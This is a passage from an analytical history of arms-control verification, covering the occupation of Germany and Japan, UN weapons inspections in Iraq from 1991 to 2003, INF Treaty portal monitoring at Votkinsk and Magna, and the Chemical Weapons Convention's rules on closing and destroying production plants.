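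Occupation is a more plausible explanation than dismantling for why neither country became a military threat again. The occupiers disbanded Japan's army, whose leaders had driven national policy, and Germany's, whose leaders had evaded the Treaty of Versailles. They also gave both countries new constitutions. In the 1920s, the German army had kept its officers, planners and secret funds, and Allied inspectors could do little about them. But occupation ended in Japan in 1952 and in West Germany in 1955, so something else must explain why neither became a threat in the decades that followed.

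In Japan, domestic politics clearly mattered. When John Foster Dulles, the American negotiator of the peace treaty, pressed Prime Minister Yoshida to rearm in January 1951, Yoshida replied that it would ruin the economy. His officials added that the Japanese public did not want it and that neighbouring countries feared it. Japan was resisting an ally's pressure to rearm, the opposite of what the Control Commission had faced. Yet Ueta, in Tanner, argues that American protection made this restraint possible. Without that protection, Japan would have faced the Soviet Union and China alone and might have interpreted Article 9 differently.

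West Germany depended even more on its allies. They stationed large armies on its soil, and its own forces were mostly under NATO command. A government that wanted to fight a war alone would have needed to build a separate command in front of foreign officers who worked with its troops every day. On the timing condition, the allies would have detected this quickly and already had forces in place to respond. The alliance also gave West Germany protection from stronger neighbours, which earlier German governments had tried to get by rearming in secret.

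Alliance therefore seems the best single explanation, though domestic politics explains more in Japan than in Germany. The two causes are hard to separate, since the occupiers helped to create both and no government in Bonn or Tokyo ever tried to leave its alliance. German voters and ministers had also restrained the army for much of the 1920s, but that restraint disappeared within months of a change of government in 1933. After 1955, a similar government in Bonn would have faced several hundred thousand allied soldiers already in the country.

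## Iraq: destruction and monitoring under the Security Council, 1991 to 2003

When the Gulf War ended in February 1991, the coalition that had driven Iraq out of Kuwait stopped short of Baghdad. Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power with its security services and a considerable army. There was no occupying force to watch it, and it had no allies to protect it, as West Germany did in 1955. The United Nations Security Council relied on inspection instead, and gave its inspectors stronger backing than the Allied officers had in the 1920s. A trade embargo was to last until Iraq complied. The ceasefire also depended on Iraq's disarmament, so the coalition could threaten to resume the war.

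### The ceasefire terms and the two inspectorates

In *Resolution 687* (1991), the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the laboratories, factories and equipment used to develop and make them. The resolution also barred Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons or the means of making them. Iraq could keep its tanks, aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Johan Molander, the UN mission leader who wrote the Iraq chapter in Tanner, thinks the Council meant the order to cover dual-use equipment so that Iraq could not resume making the banned weapons.

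The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNSCOM also decided which undeclared sites to visit, including nuclear ones, so governments sent it most of their intelligence. The IAEA knew how to account for uranium and seal storerooms, but it had no weapon designers, so UNSCOM borrowed some from the nuclear powers.

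The Council put speed ahead of consultation. It bypassed the IAEA's board of member states by addressing its orders to the director general, Hans Blix, rather than to the agency. UNSCOM had 21 members, but they met only twice in 1991. Its executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, made the decisions himself and answered only to the Council.

Later resolutions set out the inspection powers in more detail. In June 1991, Resolution 699 confirmed that both bodies could continue their work after the first 45 days. In August, Resolution 707 demanded that Iraq provide a "full, final and complete disclosure" and immediate access to sites and records. Resolution 715 approved long-term monitoring plans in October, but Iraq refused to recognise the resolution for two years. In March 1996, Resolution 1051 added a system for tracking Iraq's imports.

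### Finding what Iraq had left out

Iraq had 15 days to declare what it owned. UNSCOM had little information of its own to check the declaration against, so it sent copies to about sixty governments and asked them what was missing. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, question staff, copy documents, install instruments and take samples out of the country.

The inspectors needed these powers within weeks. In June 1991 Iraqi guards stopped a team at the Abu Ghraib barracks, where Iraq had parked trucks carrying calutrons, which use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. By the time the inspectors got in, the trucks had gone. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York directed the team by secure telephone to Fallujah, where guards fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the departing convoy. The Council sent a high-level mission, and Iraq eventually admitted to enriching uranium. It had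 done so secretly while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites.

The inspectors did not understand the satellite photographs of the calutron programme or the samples from an earlier visit until a human source explained them. Another source led a team to documents on nuclear weapon design in September 1991, and Iraqi forces then held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Molander notes that UNSCOM used human sources in only a few cases, but with very good results. Most of its intelligence consisted of images and analysis of them.

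Governments showed satellite images to Ekéus's office and to chief inspectors but would not let UNSCOM keep them, so its staff could not compare images taken at different times. UNSCOM therefore accepted the loan of an American U-2 aircraft. The United States supplied the pilot, but UNSCOM chose the targets and owned the photographs. Iraq acknowledged each notice of a flight and regularly protested against the "spy-plane".

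Speed also helped inspectors rule things out. When UNSCOM received evidence of undeclared missiles at a base in central Iraq in July 1991, a team arrived within 48 hours and found decoys. Molander, writing in 1992, says governments had greatly underestimated the nuclear programme but had sometimes exaggerated Iraq's stocks of chemical weapons. He adds that they readily accepted UNSCOM's discoveries but tended to keep their own estimates when it found nothing. This habit became much more important ten years later.

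### Destroying, removing and rendering harmless

UNSCOM set its disposal rules in October 1991. Destruction meant demolishing an object or chemically transforming an agent. Removal meant sending it out of Iraq. Rendering harmless meant either altering a machine so that it could not readily be used in a weapons programme again, or leaving it in use under special checks. Inspectors were to destroy or remove anything specially designed for forbidden weapons. For dual-use machines, they considered whether similar ones were generally available in Iraq and whether Iraq could get permission to import a replacement, because destroying a machine that Iraq could replace would gain very little time.

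Al Atheer, a complex south of Baghdad, was the planned centre for designing and building a nuclear bomb. Iraq described it as a materials research institute, and some of its equipment did have civilian uses. The IAEA still had Iraqi crews blow up the main buildings in spring 1992, because the site's laboratories and test facilities had been assembled for bomb development. The Commonwealth Institute, an American research organisation, counts 16 buildings linked to nuclear weapons and 11 linked to missiles among those the inspectors destroyed across Iraq.

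The buildings for the BADR-2000, a solid-fuel missile that Iraq had tried to build with foreign contractors, caused a serious confrontation. In February 1992 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to destroy critical buildings and equipment at three sites, and Iraq refused. Its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, argued the case before the Council in New York, without success. American warships moved in the Gulf, and on 19 March Iraq gave way. It also admitted that it had been hiding missiles and launchers. Much like the London Ultimatum to Germany in 1921, the threat of force worked while the governments behind it still agreed.

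Chemical weapons were the first practical problem, because many shells and bombs were leaking. At Khamisiyah, teams blew up in place 463 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin. Workers took munitions that could be moved to Muthanna, formerly Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. Iraqis built an incinerator there for mustard agent, which blisters skin and lungs, and converted an undamaged plant to break down nerve agents with water and chemicals. UNSCOM's advisers had doubted that Iraq could do this safely, but Molander's mission found Iraq's offer workable under close supervision. When the nerve agent was gone, the inspectors had the remaining 17 pieces of the plant destroyed.

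UNSCOM released about 200 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, an ingredient of sarin with many industrial uses, for civilian purposes instead of destroying it. By UNSCOM's last count, Iraq had used 60 tonnes, and the other 140 were still under monitoring. Molander's mission had recommended exporting the phosphorus trichloride, another ingredient with a commercial market, but UNSCOM eventually had 650 tonnes of it destroyed in Iraq.

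UNSCOM's closing reports, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), show how the rules applied to a factory full of machine tools. Project 1728 had made engines for the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile. Iraq claimed for years that the project was about welding and agricultural pumps. Inspectors traced over a hundred of its machines, and in February 1995 UNSCOM sorted them:

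| Decision | Machines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 5 | Machines that form engine chambers, vacuum furnaces, a balancing machine |
| Tag, and ban from all missile work | 11 | Special welders, a laser cutter, a riveting machine |
| Release for permitted work | 98 | 54 lathes and milling machines, presses, ordinary welders |

UNSCOM released the general-purpose machines because Iraq had plenty of similar ones elsewhere. Iraq still objected to losing the five and gave in only in July 1995. UNSCOM treated "special plant" more carefully than the Allies had in Germany, but Iraq kept 109 of the 114 machines, including the 11 under a ban. The protection this gave depended on how hard the five were to replace and whether anyone would notice a replacement arriving.

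UNSCOM treated buildings with similar restraint. It left the buildings of 12 engineering works that had supplied the missile programmes alone and monitored them instead. At the dedicated missile sites, it had only the 11 BADR-2000 buildings demolished, though wartime bombing had already wrecked many others.

### Counting what should be left

To check a declaration, UNSCOM used material balances, which resemble a shopkeeper's stock accounts:

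imported + produced = used + destroyed + remaining

Inspectors work out how many weapons remain by subtracting those used and destroyed from those acquired, and they have to estimate these figures from documents, wreckage and suppliers' records. In Iraq, this method worked best for imported missiles. Iraq declared that it had received 819 of them, and the Soviet supplier provided delivery data and engine serial numbers. Iraq had used 8 before 1980, fired 516 in its war with Iran, spent 69 on tests and fired 93 in the Gulf War. Inspectors watched 48 being destroyed in July 1991. Iraq said it had destroyed the other 85 itself, and inspectors later dug up the remains of 83 engines. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members declared that 817 of the 819 were effectively accounted for.

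The balance was much weaker for chemicals. Iraq declared about 20,150 tonnes of key ingredients for chemical agents over the life of its programme and said it had used 14,500 tonnes in production. That should have left 5,650 tonnes, but Iraq declared only 3,915 tonnes as of January 1991. It blamed the gap of 1,735 tonnes on missing delivery records, leaks and spoilage. This may well have been true, since an error of 9 per cent is not surprising in the records of a large, hurried wartime programme, but an error of that size could also conceal enough material for a substantial stock of weapons.

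In July 1998, inspectors at air force headquarters found a document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraq might therefore have kept bombs it claimed to have used. The discrepancy equaled over a quarter of the filled chemical munitions that Iraq declared after the Gulf War. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector.

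Suppliers could have closed some of the gaps. Several governments helped, but others never answered UNSCOM's requests, and it could not verify the purchase of several thousand tonnes of chemicals. By January 1999 its main open questions included these:

| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi-made missiles held by the army | 7, destroyed in secret | No remains found |
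| Fuel and oxidiser for banned missiles | 544 tonnes, destroyed in secret | No supporting documents |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard | 550, lost after the war | No trace found |
| Bombs filled with biological agents | 157, destroyed in secret | Remains of up to 60 |
| Bulk VX, a very toxic nerve agent | 1.5 tonnes, dumped on the ground | Traces in soil, amount unknown |

Iraq argued that the agent in the missing shells would have decayed long ago. But when inspectors tested a dozen mustard shells they had recovered from an old depot, the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

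Samples also contradicted Iraq's claim that it had never put VX into weapons. In 1998 a national laboratory found VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads, as UNMOVIC (2005) recounted. Iraq disputed the result, and UNSCOM had further fragments tested. International experts met in October 1998 and concluded that the VX residues conflicted with Iraq's claim that the warheads had never contained a chemical warfare agent.

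### Secret destruction

Many of these gaps dated from the summer of 1991. In April, Iraq had decided to declare part of its arsenal and hide the rest. According to an UNSCOM comparison reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq hid two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. That summer, it destroyed much of the hidden material without telling the inspectors. In March 1992, it admitted that it had destroyed missiles.

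Iraq gave up weapons in a way that earned it almost no trust. The Council had required supervised destruction, but Iraq blew up, melted or buried its weapons without supervision, partly to conceal how much it had possessed. When UNSCOM demanded evidence years later, Iraq had to prove that it had once owned items it had worked hard to hide.

Iraq kept adding to its account of what had happened to its missile engine parts. It first said it had blown many of them up in the desert. When inspectors dug there and found too few, Iraq said it had excavated the rest and melted them in foundries. Inspectors examined the resulting metal and found too little that matched, and Iraq then said the missing parts were in various rivers. Divers recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes that Iraq said it had dumped. By then UNSCOM had given up counting individual parts and was comparing total weights.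 Iraq presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than the 77 tonnes it claimed to have melted, but only 24 ingots showed any sign of engine parts.

Iraq had also kept some items out of the secret destruction. It buried its most important tools for making missile engines at a site of the Special Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, and said it had dug them up and destroyed them in 1992. It moved nearly 200 pieces of glass equipment for chemical weapons around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. According to Iraqi officials, one engineer had kept three banned missile gyroscopes at home as souvenirs.

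### The biological programme and Hussein Kamel

The biological programme was smaller than the others, but UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes it as the most covert. Iraq denied it for four years. In his 1992 chapter, Molander wrote that wartime bombing had destroyed the major biological facilities and that inspectors had found no link between the military programme and a dozen other sites, such as a plant for foot-and-mouth vaccine. Iraq later admitted that it had used that plant to make botulinum toxin. Iraq's main biological production site, Al Hakam, had also survived the war. When inspectors visited it in 1991, Iraq told them that it made animal feed.

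UNSCOM uncovered much of what Iraq had hidden by comparing its imports with the uses it declared. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to cultivate bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have needed. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Council a high risk that Iraq had used such purchases to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme but still denied having made weapons.

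UNSCOM was much more confident about the missile and chemical programmes. On 20 June 1995 it reported that it understood them well and that Iraq's essential capabilities were gone. It did not think the remaining uncertainties formed a pattern of concealment, according to the summary in *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*.

Less than two months later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, and deploying the weapons. The documents also revealed secret missile work after 1991. UNSCOM had to revise its favourable conclusions, which it had generally reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

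Import records had already exposed Iraq's biological programme, but Kamel's defection led UNSCOM to want documents or physical remains for every Iraqi claim. Kamel told Ekéus that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war, but a transcript of that interview became public only in early 2003. By then, governments had cited his defection for years as evidence of how much Iraq could hide.

In 1996, Iraqi crews demolished the Al Hakam plant under UNSCOM's supervision, five years after the inspectors' first visit. UNSCOM could have let the plant convert to making animal feed under monitoring, as it had treated many missile plants, but Al Hakam had been built for weapons and its managers had lied about it for five years.

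### Tags, cameras and checkpoints

After Iraq accepted Resolution 715 in November 1993, UNSCOM set up a monitoring system intended to be long-term. It surveyed factories with dual-use equipment, wrote a monitoring plan for each, and opened a centre in Baghdad with resident inspectors. The number of monitored sites grew to more than 300, including breweries and drug factories. UNSCOM installed air samplers at chemical plants.

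To monitor missile production, UNSCOM's engineers looked for "checkpoints", stages that any missile would have to pass through, because they could not watch every lathe in Iraq. Examples were shaping an engine's combustion chamber and casting solid fuel. The engineers identified about 50 checkpoints and pointed cameras at most of them. UNSCOM had 74 cameras at 15 missile sites, whose pictures could be viewed in Baghdad. By watching a checkpoint, inspectors could estimate how many missiles a plant had made or notice that a component had gone elsewhere.

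Each tamper-proof tag identified a particular machine, so an inspector could see whether the machine was still in its hall and whether somebody had interfered with the tag. UNSCOM tagged 38 pieces of dual-use missile equipment and required Iraq to report any movement of equipment at the 12 most important sites. If a tagged machine disappeared, the inspectors would know that a capability might be moving to an undeclared site. Five to seven resident missile inspectors made about 350 visits a year between them, mostly without notice.

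UNSCOM had built this system on three assumptions: that Iraq would cooperate, that its government had really decided to stop, and that inspectors would eventually know everything about the old programmes. All three proved doubtful. Iraq secretly developed the J-1 missile from about 1991 to 1993 in factories openly working on a permitted missile, and removed its parts before inspectors arrived. In 1995 Iraqi missile plants bought banned gyroscopes through a middleman, and officials in Jordan intercepted part of the delivery.

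The rules made it difficult to prevent Iraq from preserving its ability to build longer-range missiles. Iraq could legally build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and these used the same technology as missiles that flew slightly farther. Work on the permitted Samoud missile therefore relied on engineers, engine test stands and machine tools that would also be useful for a longer-range weapon. UNSCOM considered it difficult to draw a clear technical boundary at 150 kilometres, and weighed and measured the missiles to check their performance.

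Import controls were meant to detect new machines before they disappeared into Iraqi industry. Under Resolution 1051, Iraq and its suppliers had to give notice of listed items, and inspectors could follow them from the border to the factory. If inspectors found a listed import that nobody had reported or could explain, they could destroy it. The workload stayed small because of the embargo, and the system never had to handle normal trade.

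Inspectors also visited sites outside the list, and at one of these, in early 1996, missile inspectors found an undeclared pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. But Iraqi agents worked hard to predict where the teams would go next. UNSCOM believed the Iraqis had identified times and places in which they ran little risk of discovery, and warned that a monitoring system should have no "sanctuaries in time". UNSCOM also lacked experienced staff, because most experts came on loan for three to six months and left when they had begun to understand the Iraqi programmes.

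### The end of UNSCOM

By 1998 the Council was divided. Russia, France and China wanted to move towards lifting sanctions, while the United States and Britain did not. Molander had predicted in 1992 that the Council would stay united as long as Saddam ruled, since no government would want to do him a favour. His prediction was reasonable, but he overlooked the commercial interests of several governments and the suffering of ordinary Iraqis under the embargo.

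In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, refused. UNSCOM maintained that Iraq had to disclose and the inspectors only had to check its disclosures, because Iraq controlled the essential information. Iraq suspended disarmament inspections that month and monitoring at the end of October. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and withdrew his staff. American and British aircraft and missiles then struck Iraq for four nights, after which Iraq did not let the inspectors back in.

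In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military and security communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation now looked partly true. UNSCOM wanted to eavesdrop too, to learn how Iraqi security units moved hidden material. But the American operation also served American purposes, and Iraq's leaders could expect that information about their movements might help a foreign air force find them.

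UNSCOM's finances had made it vulnerable to misuse by the governments that supported it. Its budget was only about $35 million a year because governments paid most inspectors' salaries and supplied much of the equipment free. They also provided intelligence that UNSCOM needed to find hidden weapons and could not have gathered itself. But each government that lent a specialist or a listening device gained an opportunity to use the inspections for its own ends.

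### UNMOVIC and an unconvinced audience

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) under Hans Blix, who had retired from the IAEA. UNMOVIC recruited its inspectors as UN employees, but Iraq kept them out until the United States threatened to invade. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), almost four years after the last UNSCOM teams left.

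The inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge over those four years about the machines they had tagged and filmed, but they found one clear case of rebuilding. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had destroyed casting chambers for solid-fuel rocket motors under UNSCOM's supervision and later restored them. UNMOVIC also decided that a new version of the Samoud missile exceeded the permitted range, and had Iraq destroy about 70 of them in March.

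Inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons beyond a few old empty warheads. Mohamed ElBaradei, who now headed the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic.

American officials had already concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". An undated CIA paper with the same title claimed that Iraq still had a small force of extended-range Scuds, although UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles that Iraq had imported.

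In 1999 UNSCOM reported that it could not verify Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons. It did not report that Iraq had them, but officials in several capitals treated the unexplained quantities as a list of Iraq's stocks. The United Nations letter contains an explicit warning that UNSCOM had often accepted Iraq's declared totals without verifying them. Its balances could therefore omit weapons that Iraq had never declared. They could also include weapons that Iraq had never made, or had used in the 1980s without keeping good records.

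Months of fruitless searching persuaded few sceptics that Iraq had no hidden weapons, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a 50 per cent chance that inspectors would find them if it does. If the inspectors find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the official's estimate that Iraq has weapons to 67 per cent. If the official instead thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors have only a 10 per cent chance of finding them, the estimate falls only to 78 per cent. Iraq's success in hiding its biological weapons until 1995 encouraged the second view, which makes a failed search weak evidence that Iraq has no weapons.

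Iraq might have changed minds with production records, destruction records and witnesses who could speak freely, but it had spent years withholding all three, though some of the records may no longer have existed. Its declaration of December 2002, the last major one it gave to UNMOVIC, did little to settle the old questions. UNMOVIC and the IAEA presented their plans for the remaining work to the Council on 19 March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*. The inspectors had already left Baghdad, and the invasion began within hours.

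### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons specialists, searched the country with powers no previous inspectors had. Its members could interrogate captured officials, including Saddam, and read captured files. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the group when it published its *Comprehensive Report* in the autumn of 2004.

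The group found no militarily significant stocks. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production, though searchers found a small number of old shells. It found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, and judged that Iraq had abandoned its hopes of quickly acquiring advanced biological weapons when it lost Al Hakam. Iraq had largely carried out the secret destruction that UNSCOM had found so hard to believe.

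The findings on intent and capacity were less reassuring. Duelfer's group believed that Saddam wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. Saddam worried most about Iran. UNMOVIC reported that Iraq had earlier named suspected Israeli and Iranian weapons as a reason for starting its programmes. Saddam wanted the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed, but he was slow to prove it, partly because he wanted Iran to doubt it.

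The group estimated that Iraq could have resumed making mustard agent within months and set up a basic biological programme within weeks or months. UNSCOM had given a similar warning about biological agents in 1999. To stop such work in time, inspectors would have had to detect it almost at once, and the Council would have had to decide within days. Nuclear weapons would have taken years, because Iraq had lost its enrichment plants and its nuclear scientists had drifted into other work. Inspections therefore protected much better against an Iraqi nuclear bomb than against a few tanks of anthrax.

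### Inspections, bombing and sanctions

UNSCOM's accounts make it possible to compare how much the inspectors destroyed with how much the Gulf War had already destroyed.

| | Lost in the 1991 war | Destroyed secretly by Iraq | Destroyed under UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled chemical and biological munitions | 5,498 | 854 | 21,825 |
| Bulk chemical agent | none declared | 1.5 tonnes | 411 tonnes |
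| Key chemical ingredients | 823 tonnes | 242 tonnes | 2,610 tonnes |
| Main chemical production equipment | 75 pieces, and several tens buried | none declared | 405 pieces |
| Imported long-range missiles | none declared | 85 | 48 |

The figures in the first two columns come mostly from Iraq, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. About six weeks of intense bombing left nearly four-fifths of the filled munitions and practically all the stored chemical agent for the inspectors. The bombing did more damage to missile factories, several of which were in ruins by the time UNSCOM arrived. Bombing also required knowing where the targets were, and before the inspections governments knew little about Iraq's nuclear programme.

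Inspectors probably deserve some credit for the second column too, because inspections can lead a state to destroy weapons that inspectors never find. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had expected brief and superficial inspections. When the teams proved persistent, hiding whole missiles became dangerous, and Iraq got rid of most of them.

The air strikes of December 1998 are harder to defend as disarmament. They damaged some missile plants, which Iraq repaired, and ended the inspections that would have revealed the repairs. If Iraq had restarted a large weapons programme in the next four years, foreign governments would have had to detect it from satellite images, intercepted messages and exiles' accounts, and their record in 2002 does not suggest they would have done it well.

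Sanctions made parts harder to get, which mattered because Iraq could not make key components itself. It had ordered 305 turbo pumps for missile engines before the war and received only about 35. Despite the embargo, Iraq imported a large vacuum furnace for engine production in 1994 without telling the inspectors. Sanctions also gave Saddam a reason to put off rearming. The Iraq Survey Group thought his main aim was to end them, and the discovery of a weapons programme would have ruined his chances.

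That second effect could have been stronger. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraqi officials could conclude that full disclosure would expose their secrets and leave the embargo in place. Iklé had worried about governments that gain by cheating and lose nothing when caught, whereas Iraq's complaint was that it might get nothing in return for stopping.

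## Missile and chemical weapons plants under treaty inspection, 1987 to 2026

While Iraqi guards were holding up UN inspectors, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories with much less trouble. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, allowed this. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

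Neither side had to destroy a factory. Plants that had made banned missiles could keep making permitted ones, so enforcing the ban on new production depended on checking what they produced.

### Two factory gates

The negotiators chose portal monitoring, the continuous inspection of what leaves a factory through its gates. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which reprints an official American history, reports that each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans took up their post at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

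The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile banned by the treaty, and it still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty did not cover. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

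Inspectors weighed and measured every railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. They also had CargoScan, an X-ray machine in its own building. A cable pulled the railcar through, and the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Eight times a year, the inspectors could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

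The canister openings alone made cheating risky. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and one was an SS-20. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. But a government that breaks a treaty to get missiles usually wants more than one, and if ten of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about two in three.

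The United States no longer built any missile that looked like a banned one, so for symmetry it offered a Hercules plant at Magna that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet inspectors there checked missile stages and any cargo declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. Their apartments came with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The American inspectors at Votkinsk lived on two and a half acres and had to ask for permission to leave a day ahead, which they often didn't get.

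The worst dispute, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in detail, came in March 1990. The Americans had declared CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials still objected to its X-ray safety procedures and the storage of its tapes, among other things. A railcar carrying a missile waited in the American compound for over a week. On 9 March the Soviets let the Americans open the missile's canister, then took the railcar out without a scan. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The Americans had probably lost very little, because they had other ways to check. More importantly, the Soviet government wanted the treaty to work and was willing to settle the matter within three weeks.

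Even with CargoScan running, the inspectors never saw an assembly line. Guidance systems, engine nozzles and drawings could leave Votkinsk unexamined because they were too small to qualify for inspection. The gate check could show that the plant was not shipping complete SS-20s, but it would have revealed little if the Soviets had assembled the missiles from such parts at another factory.

The inspections at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ran out, according to the DTRA, the American defence agency then running them. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a separate treaty on long-range missiles. The INF Treaty had no end date, so its ban on production continued without inspections for the treaty's last 18 years.

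### The missile from another factory

The 9M729, the ground-launched cruise missile that ended the treaty, did not come from Votkinsk. Novator, a firm in Yekaterinburg, designed it. The United States raised the missile with Russia from 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia maintained that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres and was therefore legal. According to *The Moratorium That Was None*, an analyst's post on the missile's range, American officials raised the issue with Russia more than 30 times.

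Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. It had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft, so either kind of test could pass as legal to anyone who didn't know that both involved the same missile.

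Russia made one attempt at openness in January 2019, when it showed foreign officers and journalists the missile's launch canister near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. Russia also complained that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could fire cruise missiles. The United States denied that the launchers broke the treaty, but it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family 16 days after the treaty ended.

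The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August (*Five Years without the INF Treaty*, *Russia in Global Affairs*, 2024). Russia promised not to be the first to deploy missiles the treaty had banned, but dropped the promise in August 2025. Two months later, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country, once over more than 1,200 kilometres. They had an interest in saying so, but *The Moratorium That Was None* also concludes, from technical analysis, that the missile far exceeds the treaty's range limit.

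*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts INF verification among the systems with no known major failure, because they detected the few serious violations that anyone attempted, including the development of a banned type of missile. The United States did detect that missile, the 9M729, but through national technical means (its own satellites and other intelligence sensors, used to check compliance from outside) rather than inspections. Extending the inspection period would probably not have helped, because the inspectors' short-notice visits had been limited to listed sites and excluded production plants.

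Detection also did not lead to a useful response. According to Coats, Russia completed its flight tests by 2015, two years after the United States first complained, and then deployed the missile. The United States did not withdraw from the treaty until six years after its first complaint, by which time Russia had finished the weapon.

### Destroying and converting chemical plants

Unlike the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its members to destroy factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they do.

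The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a production facility by the final stage of production. The definition covers any equipment, and any building that houses it, that a state has designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 to make a listed warfare agent or to fill munitions with one. It also covers equipment for making other chemicals that are useful as weapons and have almost no peaceful use in the country. Plants that could make less than a tonne a year are exempt. Factories that make earlier ingredients, such as phosphorus trichloride, usually fall outside the definition because the chemical industry also uses these ingredients. The Convention puts many such factories under routine inspection.

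A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its production facilities and 90 days to close them. Closure disables a plant but does not destroy it. The owner disconnects the production equipment from its controls and utilities, disables the safety systems that workers would need to run it, and bolts steel blanks across the pipes so that nobody can add or remove chemicals. The owner also cuts any road and rail access that the destruction work does not need. Inspectors check the inventory, install seals and return to see that the plant stays closed.

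Under the Convention, the owner must then destroy the special reactors, the ordinary production equipment and the buildings. These rules are stricter than those in Iraq, where UNSCOM spared most general-purpose machines. They avoid arguments about which pumps are dual-use, though the owner may be able to buy replacements easily.

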